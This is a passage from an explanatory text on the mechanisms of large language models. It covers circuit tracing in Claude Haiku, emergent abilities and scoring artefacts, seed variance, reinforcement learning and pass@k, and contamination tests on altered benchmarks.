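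Only about one random arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data probably contained no easy starting positions. But each of the million training solutions ended with the solved board and the end token. The network had learned to produce the end token when the solved board followed a long list of moves, but not when the same board appeared at the start. The compression score measures this kind of failure, in which two sequences lead to the same state but the network treats them differently.

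### Partial world models and local rules

A network can have a world model and still rely on local rules. Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves, but it works out much of the board with rules that each cover a few squares. Two tests help show how widely a network can use what it represents. Different histories that lead to the same state should produce the same continuations, and changing the recorded state should change every later output that depends on it. The random-walk taxi network does much better on the second test than on the first.

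Neither test shows whether the network has one rule for the whole board or a separate copy for each place. Researchers could find out by removing every training game with a capture along a particular diagonal in one corner, while leaving similar captures elsewhere. A network with a general rule for captures should still handle that diagonal, but one with separate copies should fail only there. Removing the games that opened on C5 didn't test this, because the remaining games could still include C5 as a later move and captures in every direction.

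## What is found inside large language models

Researchers studying Othello-GPT could train a probe for each square of the board because they knew from the rules of the game what the network might need to represent. Nobody has a list of what a model trained on general text might need to represent, so researchers have to find out what its activations stand for before they can explain how it answers a question.

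### Tracing an internal circuit

Individual units are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate the feed-forward layers of a language model. Its units, called features, are more numerous, and only a few are active at a time. For layer l, the two steps are

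aₗ = J(Eₗxₗ)

yₗ ≈ D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

where xₗ is the list of numbers at one position in the text when it reaches layer l, aₗ is the activity of the features, and yₗ is the feed-forward layer's real output. The Es and Ds are trained weights, and J replaces every value below a threshold with zero. Training makes the approximation as close as it can while penalising feature activity, so most features stay at zero. Many of the rest respond to something a person can name, and researchers label them by reading the passages that activate them.

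The researchers then trace how the features affect one another on one prompt. They keep the attention weights fixed, so that each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. They discard the connections that matter least, group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of the main steps. Since the diagram describes the imitation, they test it on the original model by suppressing or swapping features and checking whether the answer changes as expected from the diagram.

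The imitation is rough. A version with 30 million features, built for Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. In a smaller model with 18 layers, replacing all the feed-forward layers left the most likely next token unchanged in only about half of the test cases. When studying a single prompt, the researchers add the missing amounts back as unexplained terms. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but the steps may still differ. The method also takes attention as given, so it can show what information moved from one position to another, but not why.

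In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Haiku and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their examples come from these successes, and even these explanations cover only a small part of what the model does. The examples can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

### Adding 36 and 59

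Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model estimates the sum and computes its last digit in parallel. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

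Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the size features disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last digit. Suppressing the feature for the pair 6 and 9 spread the model's probabilities over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if it still had an estimate of the answer's rough size.

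The pair features are a small lookup table, and the arithmetic of a single unit explains why the model needs some step of this kind. A feature receives one contribution from each number, g(x) + h(y), and is active if the total exceeds its threshold. Suppose that one feature responded to every pair of digits that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Because

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

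at least one total on the right must also exceed the threshold. The feature would therefore respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well, and those sums aren't 5. A feature for a single pair avoids the problem, and later features can collect all the pairs that have the same result.

Each entry in this table is used for many sums, like the cells of Levesque's grid. With numbers from 0 to 99, a hundred different sums have a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same pair feature active in text that contained no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, and the model predicted an end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for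 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace showed the same estimate and digit pairs as before. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, separately from learning to add, so its description is poor evidence of how it adds.

These traces cover only small numbers. A size estimate must be within five of the true sum to determine every digit but the last, which is easy when the sum is 95 but very hard when it has ten digits. The diagram for 36 + 59 therefore doesn't show how the model adds long numbers or how well it does so.

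### Heuristics and a helix

Two other research groups have described addition in language models differently. Nikankin and colleagues call it a "bag of heuristics". As Ameisen and colleagues summarise it, some units respond to patterns in the two numbers and others to patterns in the result, such as a range or a remainder. Each unit makes certain answers more likely, and the correct answer gets the most support overall.

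Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined how models represent numbers and found that the activations for a number record its size and its position on several circles, which together form a helix. On a circle with ten steps, 36 is six-tenths of the way round and 59 is nine-tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at the halfway point, so the last digit of 36 + 59 is 5. The modular-addition network combined its numbers on circles in the same way.

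The accounts agree on most of the parts. A feature for sums near 92 responds to a stretch of the helix, and a feature for sums ending in 5 responds to one point on the ten-step circle. The heuristics describe the units that read the helix's coordinates. The accounts disagree over whether these parts form a single algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues say that Haiku uses several heuristics and not "a coherent procedural program", and that some of its important features don't fit the circles, such as one for answers that begin with 95. But they warn that their method may not divide the computation in the simplest way, and that some of the features it found may be artefacts.

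### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have stored that answer whole, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contribute directly to "Austin".

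To test the longer path, the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same question asked about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals.

A table of questions and answers would have no intermediate entry to swap. The model may store each of the two facts much like a table entry, perhaps in feed-forward layers that work as key-value memories, but it uses the result of one retrieval to make the next.

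### Planning a rhyme

A model that writes one token at a time can represent possible rhymes for a line before it starts writing that line. Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

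Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After a line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the line is unlikely to be the second half of a memorised couplet. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the method may have missed the plan, or there may not have been one.

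### Swapping the unspoken step in many questions

One question about Dallas can't show how often models reason in steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested larger sets of questions on newer Claude models. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the activations h at layer l affects the final layer:

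Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

The average covers a thousand texts and includes effects on later positions. Combining it with the model's output weights gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the activations. The strength of the activations along that direction shows how strongly they push the model towards producing the word, now or later. Researchers can swap the strengths of two words and leave everything else unchanged.

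For example, completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" takes an unspoken step, identifying the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, similar swaps produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer. The two swaps should have worked at the same depth if the first worked only because the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6".

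A model can also do longer calculations within a single pass. When Opus 4.5 completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens detected 21, then 42 and then 49 in successively later layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different processes use the same representation. They swapped the model's representation of France for that of China in questions about the capital, the language and the continent, and all three answers changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked well for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the directions used in the swap for number words may not match the ones the model uses.

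Some abilities hardly depend on these representations. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

They then removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. This barely affected the model's performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging grammar, or finding answers in a supplied text. On questions with an unspoken step, accuracy fell to nearly zero when the range of layers was wide. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to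 hold the intermediate results internally.

This separates two kinds of processing inside one model, but the division isn't simply between recall and reasoning, because performance also fell sharply on translation and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall without multiple-choice answers. All these traces and swaps come from Anthropic's research on its own models, whose parameters are not public. The Jacobian lens can also be used on open models.

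### A lookup table of shallow circuits

Findings like these have led some people to think of a language model as a large store of shallow procedures, each carried out by a small circuit that spans only a few layers and handles a limited kind of input. The text activates the circuits that apply, and their outputs combine because the circuits all read from and write to the same list of numbers. On this view, gradient descent favours such circuits because each update improves the answers to particular examples and doesn't directly reward a method that would be useful everywhere.

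Haiku's addition fits this description well, since it uses an estimate and digit pairs instead of the school method. So do the rules in Othello-GPT that each cover a few squares, and the direct connection from Dallas to Austin that runs alongside the longer path.

But a shallow circuit can still work for many inputs. The modular-addition network had one layer and computed every sum in its table. Large models also reuse circuits widely. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, it gave a suitable synonym in each language, though the new features had to be several times stronger than normal. The argument from gradient descent is also incomplete, because networks tend to learn shared patterns faster than isolated facts.

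Another objection is that simple parts can make a complicated whole, as logic gates do. A language model is limited by how many circuits it can use in sequence before it has to write a token. Supporters of the shallow-circuits view consider that token a severe bottleneck, because one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits.

The bottleneck is less severe than that number implies, because attention also lets later positions use the activations at earlier ones, as they do when the model has planned a rhyme at the line break. But a result computed in layer 20 is available only to layers after the twentieth, at any position. To use it in its early layers, the model has to output it as text. People also rely on rules of thumb and have a small working memory, so such limits don't by themselves rule out reasoning, but this comparison doesn't explain how language models work.

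This view can't be tested properly without a measure of how narrow the circuits are. A model with a separate circuit for adding 6 and 9 in every context would be close to a lookup table. If one circuit instead serves sums, star charts and citations, most of the computation goes into recognising when to add and what to add. Lindsey and colleagues say they don't yet understand how the model does that.

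### Degrees of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three levels of understanding, and at each level the model connects things that a simple table would keep separate. They argue that whether language models understand should not be treated as a yes-or-no question.

At the first level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to photographs and to descriptions in several languages. When researchers greatly strengthened this feature, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions, so the feature affects what it writes. At the next level, a model connects concepts into facts, for example that Michael Jordan played basketball, and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. At the highest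 level, it replaces memorised facts with a circuit for the principle behind them, as the modular-addition network did.

The first level is easy to reach, since any good image classifier also connects different pictures of the same thing. The evidence for it depends on sparse autoencoders, a method related to the one used on Haiku. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that some of the features this method finds may be statistical artefacts or not hold up on new data.

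They also stress that language models often run several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, which makes any understanding the models have very different from a person's. This makes Haiku's addition hard to place on the scale. It adds pairs of digits by an exact rule that it uses in many settings, but it estimates the tens digit of 95.

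## How abilities appear with scale and with reinforcement learning

Tracing how a finished model adds 36 and 59 doesn't show when it learned to do so, or why a smaller model can't. To find out, researchers compare models of different sizes and follow single models through training. Many abilities improve steadily with size and training, but some seem to appear all at once.

### Emergent abilities

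*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. As models grow, their scores on tasks that need the ability stay close to chance and then rise well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the small models alone. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
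|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Beating chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Solving word problems better with a chain of thought than without | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

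GPT-3's developers suggested that it failed the test of word meanings because it was designed to read text in only one direction. Google's PaLM kept that basic design and passed once it was large enough. A model's failure at one size is therefore weak evidence that its design can't do the task.

The model sizes in the table aren't fixed thresholds either. Wei and colleagues note that better training data can make an ability appear in a smaller model. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model later beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU.

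### Jumps created by the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and a test gives credit only if all L digits are right. If errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

For a ten-digit answer, this gives:

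| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the second row and the third, accuracy per digit rises by 15 percentage points and accuracy on whole answers by 49. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero and so looking unable to add.

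Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The share of completely correct answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell steadily. With enough test questions, the researchers could detect that even the smallest model did better than chance.

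They also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple choice. A multiple-choice score can jump because it counts only the model's top option. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. When they used a score based on the probabilities instead, the jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

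This objection is about how suddenly an ability appears. It doesn't imply that small models can do what large ones do, since a sum with two wrong digits is no use to someone who needs the total. Partial credit can also reward a different skill from the one being tested. Dziri and colleagues found that models often get the first and last digits of a product right when the middle is wrong, so accuracy per digit can rise before a model can carry digits reliably. This also shows that errors in different digits aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

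The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it improves suddenly on one metric but smoothly on a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Thresholds in training loss

Some jumps in performance remain even when it is measured with smooth scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 tasks.

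On eight tasks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (an English exam, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in both languages), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. Size mattered mainly because larger models reach a given loss with less text.

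For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option, which has no cut-off, and found the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, began to improve earlier. Lower scores are better, but a model can lower its score just by becoming less overconfident, without any knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that is always certain of a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75.

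The value of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the researchers divided it into tokens. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found the same pattern in a much smaller experiment, where models of several sizes learned to continue a recalled sequence at nearly the same loss.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. The task is much like the chains of lookups that Chen and colleagues studied. Changing how such a task is scored can't remove the gap between models with too few layers and models with enough.

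### Two groups of identical models

Developers of large models usually train only one model of each size, so a jump in ability from one size to the next might be partly luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

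One task was addition, in a format that makes longer sums easier to learn. The researchers trained 200 copies of the model at each size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, one group of copies mostly succeeded and another mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Anyone who trained only one copy at each size could have seen either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

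Averaging the copies' scores hides the two groups. If 50 of 200 copies get 90 per cent of the long sums right and the rest get none, the average is 22.5 per cent, a score that no copy got. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. There was also a real minimum size, because single-layer copies were perfect at the lengths in training but never handled the longer sums, however wide they were.

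In another experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted two rules. One moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English requires, and the other moves the first auxiliary. The rules produce different questions from a sentence like "My unicorn who has slept does move", which the second rule turns into "Has my unicorn who slept does move?" Of 80 six-layer copies, most applied the English rule to every test sentence, while some never did. The same design and training data can therefore produce either a general rule or a shallow shortcut.

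Zhao and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When a tenth of the data was MMLU questions, some copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. All the copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25 per cent or higher.

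Much of this split comes from models learning the format rather than the subjects. But format alone can't explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their models improved from the start on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format. Starting from a trained model also takes less compute than training 80 models from scratch, but it might give different results.

### Learning where to look

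In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the change inside a model that makes an ability appear. They used Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and copies saved throughout training.

In one test, models read a string of numbers, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. In a single model, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive copies saved during training. All-or-nothing scoring can't have created this jump, because the probability is a continuous measure.

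At the same moment, some attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular tokens. One attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy. To test whether this change caused the jump, the researchers took the model saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from just after it. The earlier model then showed most of the improvement, with no change to its parameters. The same method worked for repeating a word from earlier in a text, continuing a numbered list and identifying which of two people received something.

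An artificial task shows why such patterns are hard to find. The model reads 16 bits and has to compute 16 others, each of which is the parity of three of the original bits. Computing the parity of three known bits is easy, but the model has to find the right three among 560 possible combinations. When each parity depends on eight bits instead, there are 12,870 combinations, and the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When researchers pushed its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. While attention is spread evenly, gradient descent gives little indication of which bits matter, which may explain the long delay before performance jumps.

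More heads helped, perhaps because each one gives the model another chance to find the pattern. This fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, since a random search succeeds earlier in some runs than in others. It can also explain why overall loss falls smoothly while individual abilities improve suddenly, because a large model learns many things at different times and their combined effect on the loss is gradual.

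Baherwani and colleagues timed these jumps on single examples. Different examples of the same copying task became solvable at different points in training, so a jump didn't mean that a model had learned the complete skill. In the 410-million-parameter models, the most important heads for two examples overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with 5 per cent for heads chosen at random. The models seem to have reused part of one mechanism but learned separately when to apply it. This is between having one general procedure and storing many separate ones. The tasks were simple, and the largest model was small by current standards.

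### Why larger models keep rare tasks

Cunningham's theory implies that language models fail at tasks that are rare in their training data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that how rare a task must be before a model fails at it depends on the model's size.

They first analysed a simplified network that learns several linear tasks at once. Each task needs a number of features, and a network of width N has room for N of them. Feature j of task k has the utility

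u = π × λ

where π is how often task k appears in the data and λ is how much feature j contributes to that task. The best network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose two tasks each have features that contribute 1, ¼, ⅑, 1/16 and so on. If the common task makes up 95 per cent of the data, its first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so a network of width four uses all its room for the common task, even though it could learn the rare one if that were its only task. A network of width five learns something about both. If the rare task makes up 12 per cent of the data, a network of width three also learns something about both, because the rare task's best feature then ranks third in utility.

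A network also has to retain what it learns from one example of a rare task until the next one arrives. In a narrow network, updates from common tasks overwrite what it learned, so it repeatedly learns and forgets the rare task. A wide network has room to learn the common tasks almost completely, after which they produce only weak updates and interfere less with what it has learned about other tasks.

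Huang and colleagues tested this by training OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition, using 100 tokens as arbitrary symbols. Each task had 10,000 examples, and they kept half of them out of training. The frequency of examples ranged from about 1,000 in every batch of training text to one in every ten batches.

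Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples. They also did better on examples kept out of training, so they had learned something general about the task. But on modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only when examples were more frequent. A model learned less when the researchers gave it 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, even though the total was the same.

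In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often happened to push the relevant units in the same direction as updates from the comparison task, or in the opposite direction. The 1-billion-parameter model had almost no such interference.

These results support part of Cunningham's theory, because a model of a given size does worse on rarer tasks. But a larger model may learn a task that is too rare for a smaller one, and learning from common text can displace both examples and general rules. Failure on a rare task therefore isn't evidence that a model works by lookup. Forgetting examples can even prevent a model from finding the rule, since it has to retain some of what it learned from each example to find what they have in common.

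Huang and colleagues also argue that a small enough model can't match some larger ones even with unlimited data. They base this on the usual formulas for how loss falls with model size and data, but those formulas may not hold that far. Du and colleagues' finding is compatible with this argument, because they compared models at the same loss, and a small model may never reach the loss at which a harder ability appears. The experiments don't cover tasks that are entirely missing from the training data.

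### Small errors on long tasks

The arithmetic of the ten-digit answer also applies to tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693. Improving accuracy on each step by less than one percentage point therefore gives the model the same chance of completing a task ten times as long.

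METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

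Suppose that a model has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute's worth of work. If T is its 50 per cent horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

On this assumption, the chance of a fatal error per minute is about 18 per cent for GPT-4, 0.3 per cent for GPT-5 and 0.07 per cent for a model with a 16-hour horizon. Models can handle much longer tasks just by making fewer errors or correcting them better, without suddenly gaining a new ability.

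METR also uses an 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Under the formula, it is 0.32T, or about five hours when T is 16 hours. It should be shorter in practice, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and a model will fail some short ones. In "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80 per cent horizon doubles every 4.2 months.

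When models succeed less often on longer tasks, the cause could be random slips or, as Cunningham suggests, unfamiliar parts in those tasks. Repeating the same task can help separate the two, because a model that makes random slips should sometimes succeed, while one that lacks a necessary skill should keep failing.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Repeated attempts are also central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new methods or makes it more reliable at using methods it already had. In this kind of training, a model writes many solutions to problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes the successful solutions more likely. This improves results in mathematics and programming.

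The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p each time, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 20. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the remaining 40.

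| | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 32% | 80% |
| Trained model | 54% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of reversal across several model families and training methods, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this training can achieve. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one added new ways of reasoning.

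However, a model that gets many attempts at a problem can succeed by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including it. Checking the written reasoning as well as the answer reduces this problem. Programs that must pass many tests are also harder to get right by chance.

Whether an ability counts as new also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a solution combines six steps, and the base model gets each right 10 per cent of the time. It would complete all six about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail in all of 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the model completes all six 53 per cent of the time. This would look like a new ability in a test with 1,000 attempts (k = 1,000), although the base model could already do each step some of the time.

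Later studies report that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine known skills in new ways, and that longer training can help them outperform the base model even when it gets many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, can produce such gains. These claims can be compatible with Yue and colleagues' results, because a short training run may only make existing solutions more common, while a longer or better-ordered run may build on solutions that were once too rare to find.

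Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, those solutions needn't be stored answers. A base model that solves an unseen problem once in 20 attempts may be working it out, but unreliably. Without further training, someone using the model would still have to pick the correct solution out of the 20. The pass@k metric leaves out this difficulty, because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct.

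## Tests with altered versions of familiar problems

When a language model solves a published problem, it may have worked out the answer or recalled it from its training data. To find out which, researchers change the parts of the problem the model could have memorised, keep the reasoning it requires, and compare scores on the two versions. A lookup table would fail the altered version, while a model with a general method should do equally well on both.

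Most results fall in between. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the answers to an old test and solves new problems of the same kind with probability r. Then

old score = m + (1 − m)r and new score = r, so m = (old score − new score) / (1 − new score)

A model that scores 80 per cent on the old test and 67 per cent on the new one has memorised about 39 per cent of the old answers, including many it could have worked out anyway. If a model scores 97 per cent on the new test, memorisation can raise its score on the old test by at most three points, so comparing the scores hardly detects it.

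The formula assumes that the two tests are equally hard, which is often untrue. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine, so 52 + 37 is 100 instead of 89. The method of adding is the same, but a person who learned it in base 10 would make more mistakes at first. A drop in score shows that a model does better on familiar material, but not that it has no general method.

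### Base 9 and school arithmetic

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on 11 tasks with altered rules, including sums in base 9, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of the programming language Python that counts positions from one instead of zero. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rules. The models did much worse than on the usual versions but usually better than chance, so they had neither memorised everything nor learned methods that carried over fully. All the models dated from before developers used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought, so the scores do not measure the abilities of current models.

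GSM8K is a set of school word problems long used to compare models. Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote a new set, GSM1k, to match its style and difficulty for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models, notably in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 13 per cent lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading GPT and Claude models scored hardly any lower. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps (r² = 0.32), which suggests that they had memorised some of it. Memorisation probably wasn't the only cause, because developers may also have trained on similar problems or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K. Many of the models with the largest gaps could still solve new problems.

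In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Many models' scores fell, though GPT-4o's barely changed. The researchers then added a clause with an irrelevant number. In a problem about how many pencils are in five boxes of 12, the clause might be that three of the pencils are slightly short. Models often subtracted the extra number, and accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by less than a third of that. Most school problems require every number given, so these models had probably learned to use them all, a shortcut that works on ordinary problems. Changing the numbers alone wouldn't reveal this fault, which is different from memorising answers.

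Leading models have since scored close to the maximum on school problems of this kind, so the large drops in scores found in 2024 are not evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Researchers can look for it by comparing scores on an old exam with scores on a newer one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reports that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower. The models may have seen the 2024 problems in training. But each year has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes a score by more than three percentage points.

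Researchers can also reword a question, though this is easy to do badly. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions so that they referred to key people and things indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5 to 54.5 per cent. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 68.8 per cent, while GPT-4o's did not fall. These figures are weak evidence of memorisation, because an indirect reference adds a step, which makes the question harder. The paper's breakdown by subject also implies an average drop of 11.5 points, not seven. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2 per cent on the original questions, close to guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in how the researchers collected its answers.

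Another of their tests avoids the problem of difficulty. They hid one of the wrong options and asked for its exact wording, which a model wouldn't learn just from knowing the subject. GPT-4o reproduced it for 15.6 per cent of the questions. It could have guessed some of these, such as a missing number in a regular series, but probably not all. The six models were already old when the paper appeared in March 2026, so the results don't show how much newer models have memorised.

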